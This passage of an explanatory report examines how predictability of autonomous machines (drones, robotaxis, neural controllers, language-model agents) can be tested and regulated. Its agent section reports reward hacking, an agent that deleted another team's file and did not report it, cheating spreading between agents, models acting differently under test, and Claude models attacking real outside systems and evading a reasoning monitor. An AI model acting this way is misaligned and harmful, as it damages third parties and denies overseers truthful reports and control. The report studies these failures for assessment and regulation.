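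One reply is to tie each figure to a stated operating domain. California did this when it closed the freeways to Waymo but left the surface streets open, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems. This works well when someone can check whether the machine is inside its domain, for example by using a map to see whether a car is on a freeway. An army could likewise limit the drone to daylight and to places without buses. But it can't usefully limit the drone to places without decoys, because the enemy decides where to put them and tries to make them look real.

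Another option is to keep monitoring the machine in service. If a fleet drives millions of miles a week, monitoring would reveal a doubling of its injury crashes within months. That requires good data, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) judges the federal system too weak for continuous monitoring, partly because companies don't have to report their mileage. Monitoring helps much less with attack drones, because the drone destroys itself, the evidence of what it hit lies in enemy territory, and the army may learn of a mistake only from the other side.

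Makers can also retest after every change. Under the 3/n rule, the test count restarts at zero for each new version unless the maker can show that the old results still apply. Simulators make this much retesting feasible, but road testing can't keep up with frequent updates. Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions because separating them by version would weaken the statistics.

Passing a retest doesn't establish that a fix will work on the road either. Waymo says it evaluates every candidate version before release. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the federal road-safety agency NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents occurred after the date Waymo gave for fully installing the new software.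 Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

These replies make test results usable for a road vehicle whose regulator can restrict where it drives and see its crashes. For the drone, a reviewer could still use the statistics to reject a claim. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor accepts that assuming nothing changes is normally wrong, but recommends checking whether a claim would hold even under that assumption. For example, 100 flights without a failure can't support a maker's claim of a failure rate of one in 1,000, even if nothing changes, because they only put an upper bound of 3% on the rate.

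To approve the drone, the reviewer would need its failure rate under each stated condition and the results of an adversarial search, in which an independent team looks for the worst case as an enemy would. The important results are how many attempts the team needed to make the drone strike a bus and whether an enemy could use the same tricks. Even with a failure rate of 0.1%, a drone that the team could fool on the third attempt would be a poor choice against a capable enemy.

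## Do these methods reach large models that act as agents?

Engineers can prove that a robot directed by a very large model will avoid an obstacle, but only by verifying the much smaller neural network that steers it and leaving the large model out of the proof. They can't do the same for a language model agent, which runs code, opens files and sends messages to complete a task, because no equations describe what the internet will send back. Evidence about these agents comes mostly from tests, and in 2026 several tests turned out to rest on a false assumption about the computer network they were running on.

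### What fails first

A model with a billion parameters is about 180,000 times the size of the quadrotor controller, which has 5,572 weights and constants. Size alone doesn't always prevent verification, since α,β-CROWN worked on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each of those queries concerned a single answer. When Nath and colleagues analyzed a path-planning network of only 756 neurons in a closed loop, the computed sets grew without limit, although the simulated paths did not. Manganaris and colleagues see a dilemma, because the complexity that makes learned robots useful also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them.

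A robot obeys known physics, but a software agent's next state depends on what a website returns, whether a server has a flaw and how a colleague answers an email. If an engineer allows for any possible response, the reachable set will contain nearly every outcome. The agent's own output creates a similar problem, because language models usually pick each word at random according to calculated probabilities, few of which are exactly zero. The reachable set therefore includes almost any text, however unlikely.

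Specifications are the other difficulty. Manganaris and colleagues illustrate a formal specification with a robot in a small office building, which must keep visiting two offices and never enter the conference room while it is busy. Checking this requires a labelling function, which gives the basic facts for every state, such as whether the room is busy. A rule for a software agent in a security exercise can look just as simple:

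□ ¬(attack ∧ outside)

This means the agent never attacks a system outside the exercise. But somebody has to label every computer the agent might reach as inside or outside, and both the agent and its testers can get those labels wrong.

Network size is usually the first obstacle to verifying a robot, and engineers can get around it by proving a property of a smaller network. A faster verifier would not help with a language agent until somebody supplied the equations and the labels.

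### A small tracker under a large planner

In the 2025 system that Nath and colleagues built, a large planner proposes a path and a tracking controller of at most 100 neurons turns the path into commands. The tracker can be this small because its only input is the robot's distance from the next few points on the path. Before the robot sets off, the researchers sample many paths from the planner and use reachability analysis to compute the sets of states the robot could reach while following each one. If these sets avoid the obstacles and end inside the goal, the path goes into a library. When the planner later proposes a new path, the robot follows the closest one in the library. Because the robot follows only paths that have been checked, a proposed path through a wall does no harm, and the planner can be of any size.

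The method helped most with the worst planner. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, drew paths for a simulated wheeled robot. When the tracker followed them without a proof, only 16% of 50 trials were safe. A planner trained for a simplified two-dimensional quadrotor did better. Of its 126 paths, 78.5% were safe when the drone executed them without correction, and 94.4% were safe with the tracker. Every path in the library is proven safe within the model. Part of the improvement comes from discarding bad paths, which a regulator has no reason to object to.

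The proof matters more than having a second network. One learned safety filter was trained on sampled states, with no proof about the states in between, and it kept a simulated vehicle safe in only 46.4% of 1,000 runs. Rare failures were also hard to find by testing. On one path, a million simulated flights produced seven collisions, while the computed set overlapped the obstacle immediately. An overlap alone is inconclusive, but the seven collisions show that this danger was real. The path would easily have passed a test that allowed violations in up to 1% of flights.

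The price is that the robot may not do quite what the planner proposed. Nath and colleagues calculate how many paths C they must sample to have a probability of at least 1 − α of closely imitating a given proposal:

C ≥ ln(1/α) / p

Here p is the chance that a single sample is close enough to the proposal. If p is 5%, 60 samples give a 95% chance of a close match. The result assumes that there are no disturbances and that the program can certify the nearby paths.

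The proofs are still slow and narrow. For a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, the computation took 36 minutes and covered five seconds of flight, from starting positions within ten centimetres of a given point in each direction. Comparing the stored sets with a new arrangement of obstacles takes about 0.12 seconds, but the result is reliable only if the obstacles have been located correctly. The guarantee also depends on assumed limits on gusts and, in some of the tests, on a trained network used in place of the equations of motion.

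In one test on a real robot, Gemini had instructions to drive over a burger and avoid all other food and drink. The proof covers only coordinates, so it depends on somebody marking where each item is. Such a proof could show that the fuel-depot drone will reach the object its planner chose, but not that the object is a fuel tank.

### What can 25 scenarios support?

With language agents, testers have to count failures. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks without doing what the task was for. The tracker covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example,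 an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

A gap that wide is very unlikely to be luck, and a company choosing between those two models has good reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra for similar work. But a model scores 4% whether it always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the rest, or cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. As with the drone's failures around buses, an operator can avoid the cheating only if it is confined to one kind of task. Two Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, scored 4.1% each, which is consistent with either pattern. According to Faisal, the company also publishes results for each environment, which should help to distinguish the two patterns.

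The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so this test could not settle whether the model meets a legal limit of 5%. Repeating the same scenarios more often would help only a little. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the 25 scenarios to measure hazards, so they aren't a random sample of real tasks. Even if they were, a model that cheated in none of them could still cheat on as many as 11% of tasks. An office could use the rates to rank models, but not to estimate how often its own agent will cheat. The company also keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the test harder for outsiders to repeat.

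OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra uses tasks closer to actual work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as another model, Sol. This supports comparing the two models on this kind of work. But the report acknowledges that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem that doesn't arise with the small flight controllers.

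Testers must also decide what counts as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that they usually rely on human inspectors or other language models, both of which can be unreliable. The benchmark plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This replaces a specification in words with a measurable one, but only for the planted shortcuts. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that if cheating goes undetected, a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test.

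A cheating rate measured on one agent alone may not hold when that agent works in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

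The operating domain for such an agent therefore has to include what other agents have done, which testers don't always control. Faisal describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, even though they should have stayed isolated.

### An exercise on the open internet

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a more serious failure of this kind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents across seven runs, its models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Each exercise gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to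 a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

On a sealed network, even a model that attacks everything within reach harms nobody outside the exercise. A perfect record there is therefore no evidence that the model will leave outsiders alone when the connection is open. A proof that assumes no outside computer is reachable has the same problem, because its conclusions don't cover an attack on one.

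Unlike a flight controller, a language model reads a description of its operating domain, and here the description was wrong. The models responded differently to evidence of the error. In its written reasoning, Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. With Mythos 5, clearer signs that the network was real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. Testers who had studied only one of these models could not have assumed that the other would react the same way.

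Anthropic had not predicted any of this from its pre-release tests, which had never combined mixed signals about whether the network was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built simulations of such situations. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The simulation therefore doesn't measure how often they would do the same on a network they had identified as real.

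### Can anyone forecast the next task?

An average rate doesn't tell an operator how an agent will do on a particular task, so researchers have tried to forecast individual results. In the two cases from Zhou and colleagues described earlier, using every available task feature reduced forecasting error by only 16% for agents in a simulated arena, and the forecaster for GPT-3's data cleaning still let through 54% of the failures.

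Those tasks were short, while the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. One unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether its network was real and wrongly concluded that the network was a replica. It later corrected the mistake and stopped its attack. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most cases. Even a forecaster with the complete record up to one of those points could have given only a probability that the model would stop.

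If a model acts harmfully in 80% of identical situations, the best possible forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.16. At 30%, the best score is 0.21, which is worse. So in that simulation, the newer Claude models were safer than Mythos 5 but less predictable under the forecasting definition.

When failures are rare, forecasts can score well without identifying which runs will fail. Anthropic's first report, in July, covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, made up the three incidents it disclosed. Forecasting that rate for every run would have given an almost perfect Brier score of 0.00004, much as always saying "98%" did for the drone. To identify the dangerous runs, a forecaster would have needed details of each exercise, such as whether it had a permitted solution.

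The agent's own account of its situation was also unreliable. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the hours of work that preceded them. These copies were much more likely to identify the outputs as coming from a real system.

### Guards on what an agent may do

Runtime monitors, at least simple ones, carry over to language agents better than proofs do. A separate program checks each action the agent requests against written rules about which files it may change, which addresses it may contact and how much it may spend, and refuses anything the rules don't allow. As with the switching design for aircraft, engineers can know the rules will hold without understanding the network. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

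Those exercises relied on isolation as their guard, but it was missing. An inspector could have discovered this by trying to open an outside connection, without knowing anything about the model. A certificate for an agent's guard should therefore rest on a check of the installed system, because even a correctly designed guard fails if someone configures it wrongly.

Simple rules also can't catch a permitted action that is a mistake. The agent in Faisal's example needed permission to delete files in order to do its job, and a rule granting that permission would have let the agent delete the other team's file. A guard that catches such mistakes has to interpret the situation, which makes the guard harder to verify.

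Anthropic tested several monitors of this more ambitious kind on its three main incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and a filter from its coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents. Another monitor, which examines a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the attack as harmless after the reasoning described the environment as simulated. A car's monitor has the same weakness if it relies on the learned controller's camera. An assessor should check whether a monitor relies on the model it supervises for its facts before giving the maker credit for it.

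## Where does law already set measurable limits on uncertain machine behaviour?

Law already sets numerical limits on how many landmines may stay dangerous after a battle and on how often an aircraft's systems may fail catastrophically. Both limits apply to machines whose parts fail for physical reasons that engineers can study one at a time. For machines that run on neural networks, lawmakers have mostly avoided numbers and instead require the maker to follow a process, or to show that the machine drives at least as well as a good human driver.

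### Mines that have to stop working

Landmines can kill people decades after a war ends. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the treaty under which states are now discussing autonomous weapons, therefore limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery can stay active. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, for instance when a battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The same limits apply to most mines laid by hand, unless soldiers fence and guard the area and clear it before leaving.

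If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, the limits allow up to 1,000 to fail to self-destruct within 30 days and up to ten to still be live after 120. Engineers can check the second limit by testing the mine's two mechanisms separately, instead of watching thousands of mines for four months. If self-destruction fails at most one time in ten and the backup at most one time in 100, both fail at most one time in 1,000, provided the failures are unrelated. By the 3/n rule, about 30 tests of the first mechanism and 300 of the second, all without a failure, would support those figures, compared with 3,000 for the whole mine. The calculation would be wrong if a single fault, such as a badly made circuit board, could disable both mechanisms.

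However, the wording makes the limits hard to enforce. A state must have its mines "designed and constructed so that" they meet the limits, so it can argue that the design was sound even if too many fail on a battlefield. The annex does not specify a test, a sample size or the ground and weather in which the limits must hold. The protocol also has no inspectors, and states only report each year on the steps they have taken. States could also postpone compliance for older mines by up to nine years.

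The same annex also requires an anti-personnel mine to produce a detector signal at least as strong as that from eight grammes of iron. This limit is much easier to check than a failure rate, because an inspector can test a single mine in a few minutes. A failure rate describes a whole population of mines and depends on where they land.

Most states have since given up anti-personnel mines altogether under a separate 1997 treaty. The numerical limits now matter mainly for countries that never joined it, including China, India, Russia and the United States.

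### A one per cent promise about cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters smaller bomblets, some of which fail to explode and remain on the ground. When states began negotiating a ban in 2007, some wanted to exempt bomblets that had a self-destruct mechanism or failed less than 1% of the time. Supporters of the exemption often pointed to the Israeli-made M85 bomblet. Many countries, including Norway, had bought it because producers presented test results with failure rates as low as 1%, according to Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines.

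*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared these claims with the duds that clearance teams found in southern Lebanon after Israel used the weapon in 2006.

| Where the figure comes from | Share of M85 bomblets that failed |
|---|---|
| Usual claim | Under 1% |
| Norwegian tests in 2006, average | 1.11% |
| The same tests, strongest propellant charge | 1.47% |
| Three strike sites in Lebanon | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

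The M85's makers had measured its failure rate in a different distribution of situations from the one in which armies used it. The tests were careful, but the conditions were easy. Bomblets that land on hard ground usually explode on impact, so the self-destruct mechanism was rarely needed. Without it, the Norwegian tests would have produced only 26 more duds. Israeli and British guns can also use a stronger propellant charge than the Norwegian guns could. A stronger charge spins the shell faster, which can damage the bomblets as they leave it.

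A fixed limit also gives people a reason to change what they count. Some manufacturers and states counted only "hazardous" duds, those whose fuze had armed. In an example from King and colleagues, 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, 35 of them armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the "hazardous dud rate" is 0.7%, which would pass a 1% limit. In 2007, Germany proposed a limit that counted only hazardous duds. When Norwegian researchers put unarmed duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, 24% of them exploded.

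An average can hide a higher failure rate. The British defence ministry combined a 2.3% failure rate from one trial with a 0.74% rate from a different type of test, and reported 1.9%.

King and colleagues warn that even 10,000 bomblets are often too few to support a claimed failure rate below 1%. Under the 3/n rule, far fewer would be enough, but the rule assumes independent tests. Bomblets from the same shell are likely to fail together because they share the same spin, release height and patch of ground. Human Rights Watch reports that each M85 shell holds 49 or 63 bomblets, so 10,000 of them come from only about 160 to 200 shells.

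The study concluded that nobody could accurately check whether a weapon complied with a failure-rate limit. Its publisher, Norwegian People's Aid, was campaigning against the exemption, so some caution is warranted. But one of its three authors was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute, and Norway had M85s in its stockpile. A modest counting error also could not explain the gap between 1% and 10%.

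The *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, which states adopted in 2008, contains no failure rate. It exempts a munition with explosive bomblets if it has all five of these features:

- It contains fewer than ten bomblets.
- Each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

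The M85 fails because a shell holds far more than nine bomblets, and bomblets of its type weigh about 300 grams. An inspector can establish this by counting and weighing the bomblets. Design features are also easy to copy into national law, and Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) repeats these five almost word for word.

The third feature describes a small autonomous weapon, a bomblet that searches the ground below it with sensors and fires when it detects something that resembles a vehicle. The convention treats this as a reason to permit the weapon, since a bomblet that seeks a target is less likely to hit everything in the area. But it doesn't limit how often the "single target object" may be a civilian vehicle, such as a bus. King and colleagues note that running enough live-fire tests of such weapons to produce reliable statistics would be prohibitively expensive. The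 drafters avoided a limit on duds that couldn't be checked, but the design test they used instead leaves the rate of targeting errors unmeasured.

A limit on the dud rate would also have left the number of duds unlimited. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* calculates that about 40,000 duds would have remained even if every cluster munition used over southern Lebanon in 2006 had met the 1% standard. Similarly, if the law allowed the fuel-depot drone one wrong strike in 100, an army that launched 10,000 of them could make 100 wrong strikes and stay within the limit.

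### One failure in a billion flight hours

Under the certification rules for large airliners, a catastrophic failure of the aircraft's systems must be "extremely improbable". The official guidance interprets this as an average of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, for each type of failure that could cause a catastrophe. The figure comes from a budget. Regulators started with a historical record of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that about 100 different failures could each be catastrophic:

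10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. The target has still been useful because engineers can divide it among the parts of an aircraft.

Testing an airliner for a billion hours would take one aircraft 114,000 years, so engineers measure how often each part fails and calculate how often the whole system will fail. If three independent control channels each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A shared fault would invalidate this calculation, so the rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic.

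This method doesn't work for software, because software doesn't wear out at a rate that engineers can measure on similar units, as a pump does. A program that contains an error fails whenever the triggering situation arises, so its failure rate depends on how often that situation occurs, and three identical copies fail together. Confirming a rate of one failure per billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure.

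Aviation regulators set an assurance level for software according to how bad a failure would be, and the level determines how much work the developers must do. The usual standard, DO-178C, lists 71 objectives for the highest level. For example, developers must trace the code to written requirements and test that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Completing all 71 doesn't produce a probability of failure, but regulators accept the process because software developed this way has a good record.

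Neural networks don't fit this process well either. The code that runs a network consists mostly of multiplication and addition, so a few tests can exercise nearly all of it without showing how the trained network will behave. None of the trained weights corresponds to a written requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation regulators that the behaviour of such systems may be difficult to describe fully through requirements.

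*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes "learning assurance" as EASA's equivalent of the process for ordinary software. Under this process, developers must define the operating domain, show that their data represents it, and document how they trained and tested the network.

In guidance published in March 2024, EASA also asks developers for performance metrics that give a cautious estimate of how likely each kind of failure is, where a safety assessment needs figures. Developers might start with the network's error rate on the data used to develop it and add an allowance for doing worse on new data. If a network is wrong on 1% of the pictures used to develop it and the allowance is half a percentage point, they would assume an error rate of 1.5%. EASA warns that such error rates are averages and that connecting them to the probabilities in a safety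 analysis remains challenging.

Because experience is limited, the 2024 guidance would at first accept no machine learning in components at the two highest assurance levels. The highest remaining level for onboard equipment usually covers failures that the rules allow about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that failures are no more frequent than that takes 300,000 hours without one. Developers could plausibly collect that much evidence from a fleet or simulators, but not three billion hours. The restriction therefore keeps neural networks out of the jobs for which nobody could measure the required failure rate.

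EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI trustworthiness. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two stages, covering AI that assists people or works with them. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next guidance, which extends to advanced automation with no human present and to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind many learned controllers. Comments closed on 12 August. Both documents were still proposals when EASA described them to the conference in September.

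### A careful driver as the yardstick

UN Regulation 157, in force since 22 January 2021, governs systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. It requires them to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, with a "competent and careful human driver" as the standard.

The regulation's guidance represents this driver with a simple model. When another car starts to cut in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If the driver is closing on the other car at 10 metres per second and that car holds its speed, the gap shrinks by about 21 metres before their speeds match. Simulations with the model are used to separate cut-ins where a good driver could have avoided a crash from those where a crash was unavoidable. The automated system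 must avoid a crash wherever the model driver could have.

This comparison with a human gives a definite pass or fail because the task is narrow. The car follows a lane, another vehicle moves into it, and the main response is to brake. A robotaxi also has to interpret a police officer's hand signals and judge whether a child on the pavement is about to run.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules keep the competent and careful driver as the benchmark but depend much more on process. According to Japan's representative, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' record of the negotiations, *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety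 case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single bright-line measure of performance.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed amendment to the draft guidance calls the careful driver a "general concept". Each manufacturer would explain how it applied the concept, and could compare its system with either a reference driver or a description of good behaviour. Neither approach would be considered better.

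Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria for judging compliance. The result also depends on which human drivers are used for the comparison. Suppose drivers average four crashes per million miles, but drunk and reckless drivers cover a tenth of the miles and have half the crashes. The rest then have about 2.2 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi with three would crash less often than the average driver but more often than the careful ones. Even estimates of the ordinary human crash rate can differ by a factor of five, as the figures for San Francisco showed.

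The looser approach has good reasons behind it. No list of tests could cover everything a robotaxi will meet, and makers could design their systems to pass the listed tests. But the value of a safety case depends on who reviews it, so Consumer Reports asked for independent assessment to keep safety cases from becoming "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wanted companies to report the miles they drive, because a crash rate can't be calculated from crash counts alone.

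The forum approved two versions of the rules. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which binds nobody directly. Participating countries are expected to start incorporating it into national law but may decline if they give their reasons, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The other, draft UN Regulation 185, is for countries that use the UN's vehicle approval system. UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month, but the UN's formal notice (2026) allows six months from 30 July for objections to the draft regulation. The draft regulation was therefore not in force in early December 2026, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. A vote on the guidance could follow in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global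 Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Accuracy that the maker has to declare

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It sets no minimum levels. The maker chooses suitable metrics and must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

Suppose a company sells a system that shuts the valves in a gas network when it detects a leak, and declares that it detects 97% of leaks. An inspector can test that figure, but whether it is high enough depends on the word "appropriate", and legal experts reading the same files disagreed widely about this article. A declared figure is still useful because buyers can compare products and a false figure is evidence against the maker. Declared figures can also vary with the task, unlike a single limit set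 in the Act.

The robustness duty is less definite, requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. If a system keeps learning after sale, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later learning. Developers must also protect systems against inputs that attackers design to cause mistakes. The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of these duties, although it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

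The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and a year later for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, because the technical standards that would help companies comply were not ready.

Lawmakers must take Article 15 into account when they write rules for cars and aircraft, although it does not apply directly to either. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to that part of the Act.

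### Judging the machine after the harm

All the rules so far apply before anything goes wrong, but courts often consider unexpected machine behaviour afterwards, when they have to decide what somebody knew or should have expected.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a contract made by two computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut off its market data, and few orders were left on the exchange. B2C2's trading program could not calculate a normal price for ether, another cryptocurrency, so it used a preset price of ten bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software accepted this price while automatically buying ether to cover two customers' debts. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

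Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. But nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the majority of the judges looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They reasoned that because the program was deterministic, it did exactly what he had designed it to do. He had set the price as a safeguard and had not known that anyone would accept it only by mistake, so the trades stood. One judge dissented because he thought a reasonable trader who learned of such trades would have recognised an obvious mistake.

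The court's reasoning depended on a person having written the rule, so the ruling does not necessarily cover a deterministic neural network, such as the flight controllers described earlier. The court could examine the programmer's knowledge because he had chosen the ten-bitcoin price himself. A network that had learned to quote ten bitcoin when market data disappeared might be just as deterministic, but nobody would have chosen that price.

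Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, liability largely doesn't depend on what the maker knew. An injured person has to show a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The directive counts software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

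Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider several factors, including the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The preamble adds that a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A maker therefore can't avoid liability just by showing that nobody who built the machine expected its behaviour.

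In most cases, makers keep a narrower defence if they can show that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This resembles the liability standard that Zhou and colleagues favour. If an existing search method would have found the conditions in which a delivery robot drives into cyclists, the robot's maker will probably struggle to use the defence, even if nobody at the company ran the search.

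The directive also connects liability with the rules that apply before a sale. A court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, though the maker can try to rebut the presumption. Breach of a numerical limit would be much easier to prove than breach of a duty to be "appropriately" accurate. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

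### Why some of the numbers worked

| Rule | What it fixes | What an assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Annex on mines | A number | Share of mines that fail to self-destruct or still work |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Design features | Number, weight and mechanisms of the bomblets |
| Aircraft systems | A number | Calculation from the failure rates of parts |
| Aircraft software and EASA's proposals for machine learning | A process | Records of development, training and testing |
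| UN Regulation 157 | Comparison with a human, in numbers | Crashes that a model driver would have avoided |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Comparison with a human, through a process | The maker's safety case and reports from the road |
| AI Act, Article 15 | A number that the maker chooses | Whether the system is as accurate as declared |
| Product Liability Directive | Expected safety | The product and its behaviour, after the harm |

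A numerical limit needs an event that people can count, such as a mine that is still live after 120 days. Cluster munition failures can be counted too, since a bomblet either explodes or doesn't, but the proposed 1% limit still failed because the tests did not resemble the battlefield. The mine limits may have the same weakness, as nothing in the annex shows how well mines meet them in combat. Regulation 157 has less of this weakness because a test track can reproduce a car cutting in.

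Aviation law can set a limit on failure rates far too low to observe directly because engineers know why a pump or a valve fails. They can measure each part and calculate the rate for the whole system. They can't do this for a neural network, because it has no parts with separate failure rates. Its failure rate has to come from tests of the whole network, which limits the law to rates that are practical to measure.

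The fuel-depot drone's wrong strikes resemble the M85's duds more than an aircraft's pump failures, because investigators who reach the site can count them and a limit of one in 100 is easy to test. But the M85's failure rate rose about tenfold between the test range and Lebanon even though no enemy was trying to raise it, and the drone's enemy would try to cause wrong strikes.

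## Could a predictability test be drafted and enforced?

Lawmakers can write a predictability test in one sentence, but which weapons pass depends on the wording. Enforcing the test is harder than drafting it. A country's own reviewers can demand the software and test records, but rival states will refuse to show theirs to each other.

### Five ways to write the sentence

Each of these model sentences could go into a treaty or a national law:

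- Standard: "A state must not use an autonomous weapon unless its behaviour and effects are adequately predictable in the circumstances of use."
- Rate limit: "A state may use an autonomous weapon in a stated operating domain only if tests drawn at random from that domain show, with 95% confidence, that it violates its specification in no more than one use in 1,000."
- Proof duty: "A state may use an autonomous weapon only if an independent checker has confirmed a proof that, within a stated model, the weapon never crosses the limits on place and direction of fire in its approval."
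- Safety case: "A state may use an autonomous weapon only after an independent reviewer has accepted a written argument, supported by evidence, that the weapon will keep to its specification in its operating domain."
- Use limits: "A state may use an autonomous weapon only against objects that are military by nature, in a marked area of at most ten square kilometres that contains no civilians, for at most twelve hours after each activation, and with software that has not changed since its last legal review."

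The use limits do not refer to predictability. They follow the restrictions that the ICRC recommends for weapons it would not ban, but the figures here are invented.

The ICRC's fuller version of the standard says users should be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", which requires them to understand its sensors, its target profile and its risk of error. An assessor could use that as a checklist, but "reasonable" is no more exact than "adequate". Even loose wording has powerful opponents. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats deleted a "predictable and reliable" requirement in the last 15 hours of September's talks.

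Kaplow, comparing rules with standards, argues that a rule is most worth writing when it will apply often, because the drafters then work out what the law requires once instead of leaving it to every assessor. Armies buy many similar drones and update them frequently, which favours the rate limit or the use limits. A safety case makes more sense for an unusual weapon that the drafters did not foresee.

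### Three weapons and their verdicts

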